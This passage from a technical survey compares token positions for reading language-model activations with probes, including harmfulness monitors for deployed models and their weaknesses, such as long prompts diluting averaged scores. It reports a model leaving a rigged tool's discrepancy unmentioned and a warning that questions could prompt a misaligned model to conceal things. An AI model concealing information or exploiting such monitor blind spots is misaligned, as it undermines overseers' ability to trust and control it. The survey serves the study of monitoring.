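The instruction to imagine the scene also matters. One caption is "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", and the model goes on to write that Poolbeg is a power station in Dublin. The caption doesn't mention Dublin, so the model has added this from its weights, and later tokens can attend to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that generation makes the caption's content easier to recover. Another possible explanation is that the reply adds content that is in the image but missing from the caption. Giving a separate text encoder the caption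 alone, and then the caption with the reply, would show how much the added text explains.

Averaging itself is a possible confounder. Suppose each token's state is the sum of a part s that all the tokens share and a part that depends on the current word:

h(t) = s + e(t)

Averaging over 128 tokens keeps s, the part the tokens share. If the word-specific parts are unrelated to each other, their variance shrinks to 1/128, so the alignment could rise without any token containing something the others lack. To check this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged states. The noise lowered the alignment for matched captions and images, but not for shuffled pairs. So averaging doesn't raise the score for unrelated data, but it could still raise it for related data by cancelling word-specific variation.

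The researchers prefer the explanation that different tokens contain complementary information. Their best evidence comes from captions that describe different parts of the same image, so the content clearly differs. Combining the states from the replies to those captions gave higher alignment than using any single reply.

They also tested whether the readings depend only on the text. When Qwen3-14B processed its own replies, the alignment changed in recognisable phases: a generic opening, a repetition of the prompt, recall of relevant facts, and a description of the scene. The phases disappeared when OLMo3-7B-Think processed the same text, so the words alone can't produce them. But OLMo's states aligned better with the images when it processed Qwen's replies than when it processed its own, so the quality of the text matters as well.

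### A boundary inside the reply

A researcher can also read a boundary token with part of the reply as context. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) copy the conversation partway through a reply and add an assistant header to the copy, so the original reply can continue without it. In Llama 3.1, this header is the same five tokens as the turn boundary.

They trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations, using 30,000 conversations for training and 3,000 for validation. About a third were harmful, so always guessing "harmless" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. They read the states every 25 tokens up to the 500th response token, which gave 600,000 training examples. Probes on the header exceeded 99.5 percent accuracy on the validation data in all the model families they tested, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Probes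 on the latest generated token were consistently less accurate.

The conversation up to that point is the same in both cases, so a lack of context can't explain why the generated token did worse. The header's tokens are also the same every time, but that isn't enough to explain their advantage, because on Llama 3.1 8B, inserting a line break worked much less well than inserting a special token from the header or just the word "assistant". The role marker often gave the best results, sometimes better than the last token of the header. This fits the evidence that chat training teaches models to gather information for the reply at template tokens.

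Zhang and colleagues also report that states directly after the prompt separate the two classes less well, and that states at inserted headers separate them better as the reply gets longer. Their evidence is a series of t-SNE plots for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. t-SNE maps high-dimensional states to two dimensions, keeping close neighbours close but discarding most other information. The accuracies on the plots come from classifiers given only these two coordinates, and two groups can overlap there even if a linear probe could separate them in the full state. A harmful reply also makes the harm more explicit as it goes on, so a classifier given only the text would probably improve with length too.

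Wang and colleagues changed both the context and the kind of token, while Zhang and colleagues also compared different tokens with the same context. The studies suggest that a longer context helps, but that the latest response token is a poor place to measure its effect. That token's state has to help choose the next word, which may have little to do with the caption or the harmfulness of the reply. Averaging can cancel much of this word-specific content. Inserting a header avoids it by giving the model a token at which the next step depends on assessing the whole conversation.

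The studies measure different things, so they don't show whether it is better to use an average over the reply or an inserted header. Testing this would require training harmfulness probes on both, with the same conversations. The inserted header also creates an unusual sequence, in which one assistant message follows another without a user message between them. The model's state at the header shows what it computes when it has to start a new reply, which may differ from what it uses to continue the old one.

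### Asking a question and reading after it

With an inserted header, the model's training determines what the state will represent. A researcher who wants to read one particular property can add a question about it. Tillman and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They put a passage in a user message, added a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and opened the assistant's turn. A linear probe then read the activations at the last token, from which the model would have answered "Yes" or "No".

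They compared this with two simpler methods. One was a probe on the last token without a question, and the other was the model's own answer, measured by how much more likely the model was to answer "Yes" than "No". The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, to detect wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

Of the probes, the one after the question needed the least training data, and its advantage over the probe without a question was largest when there were few labelled examples. The model's answer needed no training data and was a strong baseline, but with enough examples any of the main probing methods could beat it, by an especially large margin for wrong factual answers. Adding the model's answer to the probe's score improved little on the better of the two.

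The position of the question affects how much computation is needed. If the question comes before the passage, the software has to process the passage again for every property. If it comes only at the end, the software can process the passage once for all the questions, then process just the last few tokens separately for each. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end helped almost as much as putting it both before and after the passage.

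The appended sentence could help less in the study of user attributes by Chen, Wu and colleagues, because their probes already scored above 90 percent without it.

A reading taken after a question shows what the model can work out when asked, but not that it had already done so or would have used the answer in its reply. Tillman and Mossing also convert chats to plain text and put them inside a user message, so the model assesses a transcript rather than a conversation it is about to continue. They warn that a question could prompt a misaligned model to conceal something. A probe on the states from the original run can't have that effect, because it adds nothing to the prompt.

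They also found that probes did substantially worse on an average over a passage's tokens than on the last token. The two studies averaged different tokens and used the averages differently, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for replies. A trained probe can give little weight to word-specific variation, while CKA compares whole vectors, including that variation. Averaging therefore helps a probe less, and it still loses information if only a few tokens contain the property.

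Taking the maximum over tokens lowered the accuracy of probes on ordinary activations too. It helped when Tillman and Mossing first used a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations at each token with a few active features from a large learned list. For example, a feature for violence might be active at only one token in a passage, and the maximum preserves its value there. An ordinary dimension of the residual stream mixes many properties, so its maximum is harder to interpret.

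### Directions from replies, readings before them

The direction a probe uses need not come from the token where a researcher applies it. Persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in 2025 (not the Chen of the user-attribute study), are directions for character traits such as empathy, and researchers usually build them from whole replies. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts, one that tells the model to show the trait and one that tells it to show the opposite.
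2. Have the model reply to questions under both prompts.
3. Have another model rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and keep the replies that match their prompt.
4. Average the states over all the tokens of each reply.
5. Subtract the average for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it. The result is the persona vector v for that layer.

Lu and colleagues used the same approach to build vectors for 240 traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector: one from the average over the prompt, one from the average over the reply, and one from the final prompt token alone. It used the reply version in its experiments.

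The difference at the final prompt token and the average over the reply may capture different things. If the questions are the same under both system prompts, the difference at the final prompt token can only come from the system prompts, so it could reflect an instruction to be empathetic as well as a coming empathetic reply. The average over the reply also includes the empathetic words themselves. But response tokens can still attend to the system prompt, so averaging over them doesn't fully remove the instruction's influence. A researcher could remove that influence by running the finished replies through the model again without the system prompts.

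*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists monitoring as one use of persona vectors. Applying such a vector at the final prompt token can give a score before the reply begins, but this assumes that the trait has the same direction there as in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues' results with emotion vectors offer some support for this assumption, since readings just before the reply correlated with readings inside it.

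Even if the direction carries over, the scores may not be on the same scale. Let m_b be the average state at the boundary and m_r the average state in replies. Then scores at the boundary differ from scores in replies by an average of

(m_b − m_r) · v

whatever the trait. If this is −3, a boundary score of 1 is as high relative to other boundary scores as a score of 4 is relative to other replies. Subtracting the average for each position removes the offset, though the spread of the scores may still differ.

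A similar problem can affect steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds persona vectors while the model generates, and sets their strength as a fraction of the average length of the state at the last prompt token. If response states are typically half that long, a push set at 10 percent is 20 percent of the length of a typical response state.

### Before and during written reasoning

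A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning between the final prompt token and the answer. The activations at that prompt token can't contain anything the model works out later, but they may still predict the result, as *Knowing Before Saying* found.

How much it could predict depends on how much the outcome varies between samples. Let y be 1 if a reply is correct and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of a correct reply for a given prompt. Then

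Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is variation between prompts, and the second is variation between samples from the same prompt, which no probe at the final prompt token can explain. Suppose a model solves half the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. The variance of y is 0.21, of which 0.04 lies between prompts, so even a perfect probe at that token could explain only 19 percent of the variance. A probe during the reasoning can exceed this limit because it can detect which approach the model has taken.

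Such a probe may find some information before the matching words appear. Wang and colleagues switched off thinking mode and started the reply with "Let me recall what I know". The phrase doesn't describe the scene in the caption, but the alignment with the images rose sharply as the model processed it, before any description appeared. They connect this with a result by Qian and others, who found that the states at words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" can carry much more information about the correct answer than the states around them. A text baseline given only the reasoning so far would have little evidence to use at such a token, but it should also be given the caption or the problem.

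*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) tracks several persona vectors through the responses of reasoning models. It builds the vectors only from the tokens after the reasoning. In one example with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, steering towards an "arbiter" persona during the reasoning made the model commit to a solution and stop. The readings are harder to interpret, because the paper converts the similarities for all the personas into shares that add up to 1. If the "planner" share falls, the model may have become less like a planner, or only more like another persona.

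In other cases, the reply depends on something the model computed before it started replying. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used the pair to study a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

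The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while it processed the question. Such descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers checked with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active on the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both its own result and the tool's 492, but more strongly to its own. A probe on the latest tokens might have detected 492, even though the states that determined the answer were in the question. This is a single conversation, but it shows that a later state isn't always a better guide to the reply.

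A plan can also form at a structural token inside a text. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the same model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this rhyme in the model's state at the line break. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change into a steering vector, and added it only at that line break. The model then switched to a new rhyme about half the time. Line breaks were poor places to detect harmfulness when Zhang and colleagues inserted them, but this one comes where the model has to prepare a rhyme, so a token's role in the text may matter more than its type.

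### How probes for deployed models combine tokens

A monitor for a deployed model has to detect a harmful request wherever it appears. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind has since used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes read only the user's input, but they score every token and combine the scores. In the simplest version, the score for a prompt of n tokens is the average

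f = (1/n) Σ w · h(t)

This averaging rule fails on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 90 harmful tokens and 10 others, the average is 4.4. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same 90 harmful tokens, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Their preferred probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average in each window, and keeps the highest result. The probe learns the attention formula that sets the weights. Another version, MultiMax, keeps the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions.

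| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |

On short prompts, the plain average missed only 13.69 percent of attacks, so prompt length explains most of its failure. Training on long prompts also solved the problem for the attention-weighted average, but it took 22 times as much compute.

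The window did less well in conversations that became malicious over several turns, where it missed 26.25 percent of attacks, compared with 63.32 percent for the plain average. A ten-token window can still contain information from earlier turns, because its states draw on earlier tokens through attention. But in such a conversation, there may be no ten tokens that look harmful by themselves.

The main comparison doesn't include a probe that reads only the final prompt token. Prompt length wouldn't dilute that probe's reading as it dilutes an average, but the final token's activations might contain little about a short request near the beginning of a long prompt full of code. Scoring every token avoids this problem.

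Taking a maximum has its own cost, because each extra reading is another chance of a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar rule to measure whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They take 50 random response tokens from a conversation, generate a description for each, and flag the conversation if any description mentions a test. If each harmless token had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the rate for a conversation would be

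1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

In practice, errors at neighbouring tokens are often correlated, so the rate would be lower. Requiring agreement between tokens also helps. In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

Monitors can combine scores in a similar way while the model is replying. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that gives a score at every token and smooths it with a moving average:

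s(t) = α · f(t) + (1 − α) · s(t − 1)

Here f(t) is the score at the current token, and α determines how quickly older scores fade. The monitor needs to store only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe is harder because the labels apply to the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a polite greeting, and a probe trained to label every token in it harmful would learn to flag greetings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore gives more weight during training to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same idea applied to whole windows. It replaces the strict maximum with a weighted average that favours high-scoring windows, so the result depends less on one extreme window.

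### Choosing a position

The best position to read from depends on whether the question is about the request, the coming reply or a reply in progress. For each question, the table gives a reasonable starting position and the most important check.

| Question | Where to read | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the request contain, apart from how the model will respond? | Last content token | Every prompt ends in the same token |
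| Will the model refuse, or what tone will it take? | Final prompt token, middle layers first | A classifier with only the prompt text does worse |
| What will the first word be? | Final prompt token, top layer | The prompt includes the full template |
| How strongly does the model favour a task? | Any boundary token | The probe works on new topics |
| Does the text have a property that is easy to name, with few labelled examples? | Last token after an appended question | The model's own answer does worse |
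| Has a reply in progress become harmful? | Role marker in an inserted header | A classifier with the prompt and the reply so far does worse |
| What is a finished reply about, or what trait does it show? | Average over the response tokens | A text encoder with the same reply does worse |
| What does written reasoning add? | Final prompt token, then the same inserted token at intervals | Several samples per prompt, and a text baseline at each point |
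| Does a long prompt contain a short harmful passage? | Every token, keeping the highest-scoring window | False alarms on harmless prompts of the same length |
| Which state determines the reply? | Several positions, with patching or steering at each | The change is no larger than normal variation |
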